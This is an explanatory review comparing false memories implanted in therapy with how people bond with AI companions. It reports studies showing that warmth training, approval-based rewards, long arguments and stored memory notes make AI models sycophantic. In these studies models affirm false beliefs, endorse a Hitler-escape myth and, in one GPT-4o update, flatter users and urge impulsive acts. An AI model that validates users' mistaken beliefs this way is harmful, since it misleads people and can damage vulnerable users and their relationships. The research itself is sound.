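Recovered-memory therapy is the best-known example of therapists leading clients to believe something that may be false. The name, which practitioners rarely use, refers to attempts to bring back memories of childhood abuse that a client has supposedly repressed. The theory of repression, which goes back to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, is that the mind can keep a traumatic experience out of consciousness for years and later recover it in detail. In the 1990s, clinicians and memory researchers argued fiercely about such memories in a dispute known as the "memory wars".

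Patihis and Pendergrast (2019), in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy*, found that clients were 20 times as likely to report recovering memories of abuse if their therapist had discussed the possibility that they had been abused as children and had repressed the memories. They surveyed 2,326 American adults online, recruiting them with an advertisement that mentioned neither therapy nor repression. Of the 1,082 who had been in therapy, about 20% said their therapist had discussed this possibility.

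| Did the therapist discuss repressed abuse? | Clients | Clients who reported recovering memories |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 217 | 101 (46.5%) |
| No | 833 | 19 (2.3%) |

Of the 122 clients who reported recovering memories of abuse in therapy, 43% had cut off contact with relatives as a result, and 93% still believed the memories were accurate.

Patihis and Pendergrast describe experiments in which suggestion led people to remember, or at least believe in, events that never happened to them, such as getting lost in a shopping mall, spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding, or committing a crime. One systematic review estimated that such suggestion works on about 15% of participants, and another estimated about 30%. Guided imagery, hypnosis and dream interpretation, which some therapists use, have also produced false memories or beliefs in experiments. The leading explanation is that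 people remember a scene they heard about or imagined but forget where it came from.

The experiments don't show how often therapists implant memories of abuse. Getting lost in a mall is far more ordinary than abuse by a parent, so a client might find the suggestion of abuse harder to accept. But a therapist can repeat the suggestion every week for a year, which might make it easier to accept.

### Were the recovered memories false?

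Patihis and Pendergrast had no way of checking whether anyone's memories were true. In *Tilting at Windmills*, Chris Brewin, who thinks that attacks on repression are misguided, also objects that the survey questions don't establish whether the therapist or the client first brought up repression, or whether they discussed it before or after the client remembered anything. If a client remembered abuse and the therapist then explained it as repression, the figures in the table would be the same even though the therapist hadn't suggested anything. Such cases could account for much of the difference between the two groups.

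People may also mean different things when they say they have recovered a memory. Anderson, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,581 American adults for *Repressed memories and the body keeps the score*, and directly asked roughly half of them whether they had ever recovered a memory of childhood abuse that they had no previous memory of. 113 people said yes. But when the researchers asked what they meant, 23 had always remembered the abuse, and 38 had remembered the events but only later come to see them as abuse. Only 21 had previously neither known of the abuse nor remembered it. If clients in the earlier survey answered as loosely, it greatly overstated the number of recovered memories. That wouldn't by itself explain the gap between clients whose therapists had discussed repressed abuse and those whose therapists hadn't, because loose answers would inflate the numbers in both groups.

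Some recovered memories are probably accurate. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* describes people who talked about their abuse years ago, forgot that they had, and later felt that they were remembering it for the first time. A survey of American psychologists, *Recovered memories of abuse among therapy patients* (1995), found that about half had treated at least one patient who found outside confirmation of the abuse. About 21% had concluded that at least one patient's memory was false, and 12% had a client who later decided that their own memory was false. These are percentages of therapists, so they don't show what share of the memories was accurate. *False Memories and True Memories of Childhood Trauma*, a comment on Patihis and Pendergrast's survey, questions how far that survey's results generalise and points to research that followed people with documented childhood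 maltreatment into adulthood.

The evidence shows that suggestion can produce false memories and that some therapists have raised the possibility of repressed abuse with their clients, but not what proportion of recovered memories is false.

### Bond, authority or distress?

The bond's role is even less clear. Patihis and Pendergrast didn't measure the alliance, so their survey can't show whether clients who trusted their therapist more were more likely to recover memories after the therapist raised the idea. A long relationship isn't necessary for false memories to form, since participants in the experiments formed them without months of confiding in the experimenter. People also recover memories outside therapy. Of the 57 people in the survey by Anderson and colleagues who recovered memories of abuse they hadn't known about, only six did so in therapy. Many of the others said that a conversation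 with friends or relatives, or something in the media, had prompted the memory.

A therapist's authority probably matters, particularly when the therapist offers repression as an expert explanation for the client's symptoms. But clients often believe in repression already. About 94% of those Anderson and colleagues surveyed agreed that people can repress traumatic memories, and a similar share agreed that repressed memories can cause problems such as depression.

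Distress gives clients a reason to look for such an explanation. Among the 51 people who recovered their memories outside therapy, the most common reason for taking the memories seriously was emotional symptoms such as insecurity or depression. A bond with the therapist might also make the therapist's explanation more persuasive or harder to refuse. Researchers could test this by measuring the strength of the alliance before therapists offer an interpretation, then checking whether clients with a stronger alliance are more likely to adopt it, including when it is wrong.

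### How well the safeguards work

Human therapists work under several safeguards that might catch or limit such errors, but there is little evidence about how well they work.

Supervision lets a second professional question a therapist's ideas. In the depression programme that Glanert and colleagues studied, therapists had to attend weekly supervision, and patients became less dependent over eight weeks. The study had no comparison group without supervision, so the patients might have become less dependent anyway. A supervisor who relies on the therapist's account also won't hear about objections the client has hidden from the therapist.

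Training doesn't seem to have weakened therapists' belief in repression, though it should keep them from acting on bad theories. If the theory is wrong, a supervisor who also believes it won't catch the error. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* cites a review of international surveys in which 61% of clinical psychologists believed in repression in the 1990s, and 76% in surveys since 2010. The surveys reached different people, so this may not be a real increase. Brewin has also objected that a common survey question doesn't specify unconscious repression. In reply, *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists* cites two small studies of therapists who practise EMDR, a trauma treatment that uses eye movements. Asked explicitly about unconscious blocking of traumatic memories, 11 of 12 therapists agreed in one study and 29 of 41 in the other.

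Ethics codes limit what therapists may do and usually require informed consent. *Reflections on Recovered Memories* (2019) recommends that therapists routinely obtain consent that covers recovered memories and suggestive techniques. However, *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* cautions that warning patients about risks can itself be risky. Enforcement of the codes also depends partly on complaints, which deferential clients may be slow to make. In the 1990s, some patients successfully sued their therapists for implanting false memories. Among clients who started therapy between 1990 and 1994, 17.9% reported recovering memories, the highest share for any period, compared with about 9% of those who started between 2015 and 2017. Lawsuits may have contributed to the fall, but the more recent clients had also spent less time in therapy when surveyed.

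Limiting the number of sessions could prevent dependence. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, some clinicians named long treatments as a major risk factor for it. Dependence fell during the eight-week programme, which is consistent with this, but nobody compared the programme with open-ended treatment. Harvard Health's *Dropping out of psychotherapy* reports that dropout is as much as 50% lower in some studies when therapy is brief or has a fixed end, partly because clients have less time to drop out. Lower dropout doesn't show that clients are less dependent or better at spotting a therapist's mistakes.

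Clients with a life outside therapy have other people to ask, but patients with more support from friends and family were only very slightly less dependent on their therapist in the study by Geurtzen and colleagues (a correlation of −0.08). Clients who cut off their relatives over a recovered memory lose contact with people who might confirm or dispute it. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, 48 of the 51 people who recovered memories outside therapy had never directly asked anyone to confirm that the abuse had happened, although for some, the only other person who knew may have been the alleged abuser.

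## How people become attached to an AI

People who confide in an AI are often using a general-purpose tool, whereas someone who sees a therapist has set out to form a working relationship. Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before starting the experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The usual choice was a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used an AI designed as a companion.

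Younger people were more likely to have sought company or support from AI. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 25-year-old had nearly twice the odds of a 55-year-old. Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have done so. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they may use AI more than the general population does.

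These conversations are a small part of what people do with AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The 33% figure can also be right, because it includes people who ask for comfort only twice a year and so send very few such messages.

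### Turning warmth up and down

People who choose a warm AI may already want a bond, so Kirk and colleagues decided at random how warm each participant's AI would be. They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a stack of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of those layers to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

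h′ = h + λ·v

Here h stands for the model's own numbers at that layer, v is the steering vector, and λ sets the vector's strength. To make the vector, the researchers collected nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely.

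The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings anyone can modify, at five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The AI was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was most sociable at 1, where it even claimed to have had personal experiences.

Instructing a model to be warm or cold would have been easier, but participants could have overridden the instruction with their own requests. When the researchers simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

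The vector also increased sycophancy, which rose in automated tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants encountered. The warmer versions therefore probably agreed with people more, and being validated is one reason people feel understood. This means the experiment can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

The 2,028 participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned the AI's level of warmth, with about 400 people at each level, as well as whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions a month later. Researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session, so comparisons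 between those two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between levels of warmth.

### What a month of warmth did

Participants with a relationship-seeking AI (λ above zero) reported 6.0 points more separation distress, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero). The measure was a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. The table compares the effects on other outcomes, also in points out of 100, with the effects of the topic.

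| What participants reported | Warmer AI instead of colder | Personal topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Whether people felt understood by the AI and saw it as a friend depended more on its manner than on the topic. The topic had more effect on reliance, which here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice. So people who bring their troubles to a fairly cold AI could still come to rely on it.

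The average participant still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, though.

Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5. They were lower at λ = 1, where the AI's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behaviour. Scores rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that produced the strongest attachment.

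Whether the AI remembered people made surprisingly little difference. Memory moved them about three points towards seeing the AI as a friend and had almost no effect on most other outcomes. Warmth may partly substitute for memory, because among participants whose AI remembered nothing, those with a warm AI were more likely to think it remembered them.

The behavioural evidence is less clear than the questionnaire evidence. After a month, participants had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI as people who had met it once, which fits a growing bond. But goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting, so the warmer and colder versions didn't differ significantly overall. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest AI, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other warmth levels.

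### Wanting it more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to go back to it). The two usually rise and fall together, but in this trial they partly diverged.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking AI and rose for the other. Feeling understood declined by an average of 1.7 points a week, while separation distress grew by 1.9 points a week. Both changes were faster with a relationship-seeking AI.

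Kirk and colleagues then fitted a line to each person's ratings over the month. For 45.2% of participants, liking and wanting both rose, and for 18.1% both fell. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

To express how much the warm AI added to that last group, they calculated a number needed to harm:

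number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the pattern in the warm group − share in the cold group)

For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the dependency pattern, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. The difference was larger, at about 9 points or one more person in every 11, when people who talked about personal matters with a warm AI were compared with people who talked about policy with a cold one.

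These people were not clinically addicted. The classification used only the direction of each line, so very slight declines in liking and rises in sadness were enough to put someone in the group. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so the end of the experiment may well have put some of them there. But this applied to both the warm and cold versions, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

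The warmth also had no clear lasting benefit on average. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm AI, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average effect was probably tiny. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, didn't differ significantly either. People who had discussed personal matters ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who had debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

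The trial is strong evidence that an AI's manner can create a bond, but the published results do not show whether attached people accept more false or harmful validation. In weekly exercises, the AI tried to influence participants' moral judgements and donations to charity, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately. To assess reliance, they asked participants whether they had acted on the AI's advice, but did not check whether the advice was good.

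### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Some people spend far more than ten minutes a day with an AI. To study heavier use, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined ChatGPT records with an experiment. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers, with no person reading the text, to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language or pet names. They also followed about 6,000 people who had been among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. They received 4,076 replies to a short survey.

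Most conversations with ChatGPT were neutral or practical, and a small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them, though most did not see it as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed users who would rather not discuss the subject, or attracted those who feel strongly about it.

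Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment with 981 participants, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. In the revised analysis of October 2025, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition, and those who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive were more dependent on it.

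In an earlier account of the same experiment, Phang and colleagues reported a more favourable result for voice, which was associated with better emotional wellbeing after they adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. But participants decided how long to use it after they had been given a voice or text version, so adjusting for length of use can bring back the differences between people that randomisation removes. The revised result is therefore safer to rely on.

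Participants who used the chatbot more were also lonelier and more dependent on it, but the experiment assigned the type of conversation and let participants choose how much to talk. Someone having a bad month may talk to the chatbot more because of it. Phang and colleagues also found that people who were lonelier at the start tended to have worse outcomes at the end, which suggests that at least some of the problems existed before the experiment.

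Both this trial and the one by Kirk and colleagues found that the AI's manner barely changed people's wellbeing, but they differ on whether it changed their attachment to the AI. The British trial was twice as large and compared a much colder AI with a much warmer one, so it had a better chance of detecting an effect on attachment. It also measured milder forms of attachment than a scale of emotional dependence does.

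### People who confide in companions

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, attracts people with more openly social aims. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 of its adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

Only 11.8% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. Asking people why they use an AI may therefore miss many who have some kind of bond with it. Relying on the words they use to describe it may count too many, because a user who calls a character their boyfriend could be describing a story they are writing with the chatbot.

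Users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48). The link was stronger among those who used the chatbot intensively (−0.31) and those more willing to tell it personal things (−0.38). But intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, so someone who plays out adventure stories every evening may be doing fine.

The result for self-disclosure is unexpected, since opening up to other people tends to go with feeling better. In a Stanford article (2026), Zhang and Zhao suggest that this is because chatbots can't confide in return, may respond badly to emotional subjects, and are built to keep the conversation going. A simpler possibility is that people in distress have more to disclose, and some may have nobody else to tell.

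A Stanford survey found that the users who confide in AI companions are often the ones who are unhappy. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes this as showing that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The survey can't establish that, because it questioned each person only once and so doesn't show whether the confiding or the unhappiness came first.

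### Does vulnerability come first?

Isolation seems to make people somewhat more likely to become attached to an AI, but it is a poor predictor of who will. In the Character.AI survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell them personal things. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship as their main purpose, and single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to do so. The four-country survey mentioned earlier found stronger attachment among people with larger networks.

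Using a chatbot can also lead people to treat it as a companion. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship (0.32) and disclosed more to them (0.28), even after adjustment for how much they had done so before. Disclosing more at the start did not predict more companionship later. This counts slightly against the idea that confiding creates the bond, although a questionnaire about willingness to disclose may not capture what people actually told the chatbot.

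Engagement at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later. People who were still heavily engaged at the end reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so users may have withdrawn from friends because of the chatbot or turned to it after losing touch with them. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have fared differently.

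An experiment on people who mostly had no such bond provides stronger evidence that AI use can add to loneliness. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. About 84% used AI mostly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (−0.10), saw more people in person, and were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to AI (−0.16). Many said they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from the AI.

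Vulnerability may affect how a bond with an AI turns out more than whether it forms. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI, proposes that an AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, for better or worse. Interviews can't test this, but the idea would help explain why studies of average wellbeing find so little effect.

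The British trial gives the clearest evidence that people don't have to be vulnerable beforehand to become more attached to a warmer AI. It recruited from the general population, and warmth raised attachment within a month. Differences between people were still much larger than the effect of warmth. Participants who chose to say goodbye averaged 65.6 on separation distress, about 30 points higher than the 35.9 average among those who didn't, while warmth added only 6 points. Most of the variation in attachment comes from something other than warmth, probably people's circumstances and what they want from the AI.

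### Alliance scores for chatbots

Some researchers have given chatbot users the same questionnaires that therapy clients fill in. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of AI and other digital tools for mental health. In one, users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, rated their bond with it about as highly as clients rate their bond with a therapist in face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy. In another, people rated their alliance with a conversational AI 0.83 standard deviations higher than others rated theirs with a self-help book. If the scores follow bell curves, about 80% of the AI's users scored it higher than the average reader scored the book.

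A questionnaire designed for two people who work together will also produce a score for a book, which can't know its reader exists. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026), reviewing earlier work in *A bridge, not a destination*, object that a high score may reflect qualities that users project onto the system rather than anything mutual. A client who reports mutual respect in therapy can also be wrong about the therapist, but the therapist can fill in a version of the questionnaire too, and an observer can watch them both.

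The objection matters less for resistance than it might seem. If feeling understood makes people readier to believe what they hear, the user's own feeling could be enough, whether or not the AI feels anything in return. The objection matters more for agreement on goals and tasks. A therapist may reach that agreement only after an argument, as with the thought diary, while an AI that goes along with whatever the user proposes could get the same score without one. In the invented session, the therapist's score would probably have dipped on the night the client heard that the sister might just be swamped, while an AI that agreed there was a plot could have kept a perfect score.

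## Why warmer AI systems agree with users more

An AI's training partly determines whether it tells the user that the sister is plotting. Some of the training that makes an AI pleasant to confide in may also make it agree with users more, which would raise its validation rate.

### Training on users' approval

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure how good the answer is and another whether users liked it. With only these two, the total reward would be

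R = (1 − w)·Q + w·U

Here Q is the quality score, U is the user approval score, and w is the weight that developers give to approval. In an invented example, a reply that doubts that the sister is plotting scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a reply that confirms the plot scores 0.5 and 0.8. If w is 0.2, the doubting reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.56. If w is 0.6, the confirming reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.60. Raising w is enough to produce flattery, even if nobody intends it.

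Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But because the update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data, OpenAI couldn't say how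 much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor check for sycophancy because the model had learned to give responses that users approve of. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's usual pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the users' approval despite the testers' concerns.

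People tend to prefer sycophantic AI in experiments, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave high ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. But the ratings that developers train on favour agreement less than these findings might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points among paid workers, 8.6 among users voting on an open website, and only 1.5 in a dataset from five countries.

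Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while participants in the five-country dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So whether training on approval teaches a model to confirm an unfair suspicion about a sister may depend a good deal on whose approval developers collect and how they ask for it.

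Developers can also use an AI to grade replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to favour one of 20 values or its opposite. Copies trained to favour the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favour the opposites. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects. The result therefore shows one way sycophancy can arise, but not how common it is.

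### Five models retrained for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher directly tested the effects of making a language model warmer. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal language and validation. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

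The five models were the 2024 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. Companies have released several generations of models since then.

Each original model and its warm version answered four sets of questions with checkable answers. The warm versions had higher error rates on every set, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions, and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets.

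The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example of how an original model and its warm version differ. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version cheerfully invited the user to explore the mystery, and said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

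Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the questions. In these additions, the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the AI, mentioned what was at stake, or stated a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
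| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the AI or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Closeness to the AI | Not significantly different from 7.4 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The result for false beliefs is the closest to harmful validation, because the model could err by agreeing with the user. When users expressed sadness, the gap widened even if they stated no belief. Anger and happiness didn't significantly change it.

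Warm models still made more errors than the originals when users said they felt close to the AI, but the statement of closeness didn't significantly widen the gap either. This counts against the simple idea that an AI agrees more because the user is attached to it. However, the researchers only added a statement of closeness to a question, and the models had no history with the user. Six months of nightly conversations could affect an AI's replies in ways that one such sentence would not.

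### Why the headline figure is higher

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals, and the University of Oxford repeats this range in its announcement. None of the averages in the table is much above 12 points, most likely because they pool all five models, whereas the range describes the models and messages with the largest effects. The models differed widely. In some conditions, the warm version of Qwen-2.5-32B did more than 20 points worse than the original, while GPT-4o's losses stayed in single digits.

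The 7.4-point figure is therefore the better summary for a question with nothing added. The researchers also found that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. The 40% figure is a relative increase, so it doesn't conflict with the 11-point rise in errors, which is absolute.

### Warmth or the retraining itself?

Further training of any kind can make a model forget some of what it knew. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. The warm models gave shorter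 replies, but this explained little of their increase in errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on common misconceptions fell by 9 points with either version. They attribute the declines to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

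Shi and colleagues' control is useful because a cold style might itself protect accuracy, but it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. They used about ten times as many conversations and only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which may forget more easily. On their sycophancy test, the models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time even before the extra training, so warmth could do little to make them worse. However, the *Nature* study's cold-trained control covered only the three largest of its five models, and forgetting is a greater worry in the two smallest.

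Sycophancy also rose with warmth in the British trial. Forgetting can't easily explain that, because the trial used a steering vector, which doesn't change the model's weights. Ibrahim and colleagues found their effect, though weaker and less consistent, even when they instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them. It seems likely that warmth itself made these 2024 models more agreeable, although retraining may have caused some of the smallest models' loss of accuracy.

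### Long conversations

People attached to an AI often talk to it for longer than a single test question allows. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI play a user who is confidently wrong and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the user's opening question assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The table shows how often each model had come to assert the false claim. These figures include a few cases (2% to 8%) in which the model never gave the correct answer.

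| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The models gave in less often when the claim was an ethnic or other stereotype, but the rates still rose to between 20% and 62% by turn 25. The model weakened its position 44% of the time after an emotional appeal, compared with 22% after plain disagreement. When Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in at least half of the cases where the model gave in.

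Few real users argue as relentlessly as this one, so the rates are too high to apply to ordinary conversations. A long conversation also doesn't by itself make wrong agreement more likely. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long exchange about mathematics, science and coding before the test message, wrong agreement fell slightly. But *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models gave in to a user's medical error in 2.0% of single exchanges and 8.7% of longer ones when the user offered no evidence. A user who confides the same suspicion about a sister night after night would exert some of this pressure without meaning to.

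### Memories and profiles

Many assistants also store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such notes. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The researchers then gave five models a profile drawn from each student's conversations, asked for advice about personal conflicts, and counted how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

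The profile raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations raised that model's agreement by 25%. Neither the profile nor the full conversations had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile just before the message raised wrong agreement in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user's claim. The effect shrank to 3.5 points when a long conversation with the same invented user came between the profile and the message.

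How a system stores its memories can matter more than whether it has them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view, then later asked a model a related question. When GPT-5.2 could see the whole earlier conversation, it switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions. With notes from Mem0, a popular memory system, it did so on 41.2%. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science questions, the rate was under 4% for all three memory systems.

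The researchers trace the problem mainly to what the notes leave out. Mem0 tends to record what the user believes and omit the AI's objections. In the sister's case, the AI might have replied that slow answers prove nothing, but the note could record only that the sister is after the inheritance. The next time the subject comes up, the suspicion looks to the AI like background knowledge.

Bensal and colleagues cut the sycophancy rate from 41.0% to 12.8% by replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation. When users had accepted a correction in the original conversation, Mem0's notes led to far less sycophancy later (6.9%). Correct stored beliefs also helped models answer more accurately, a benefit that would be lost if systems forgot everything. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a system can tell when to use, update or ignore a memory.

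Memories of things other than a user's beliefs can also invite agreement. *PersistBench* (2026) also tests whether models flatter a user's identity or defer to expertise the user has claimed. Someone who confides in an AI for months will leave more of this information in its memory than someone who asks it for recipes. So attached users may well receive more validation, even if telling the AI they feel close to it has no effect. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared the replies that attached and unattached users receive.

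### Sycophancy in real requests for guidance

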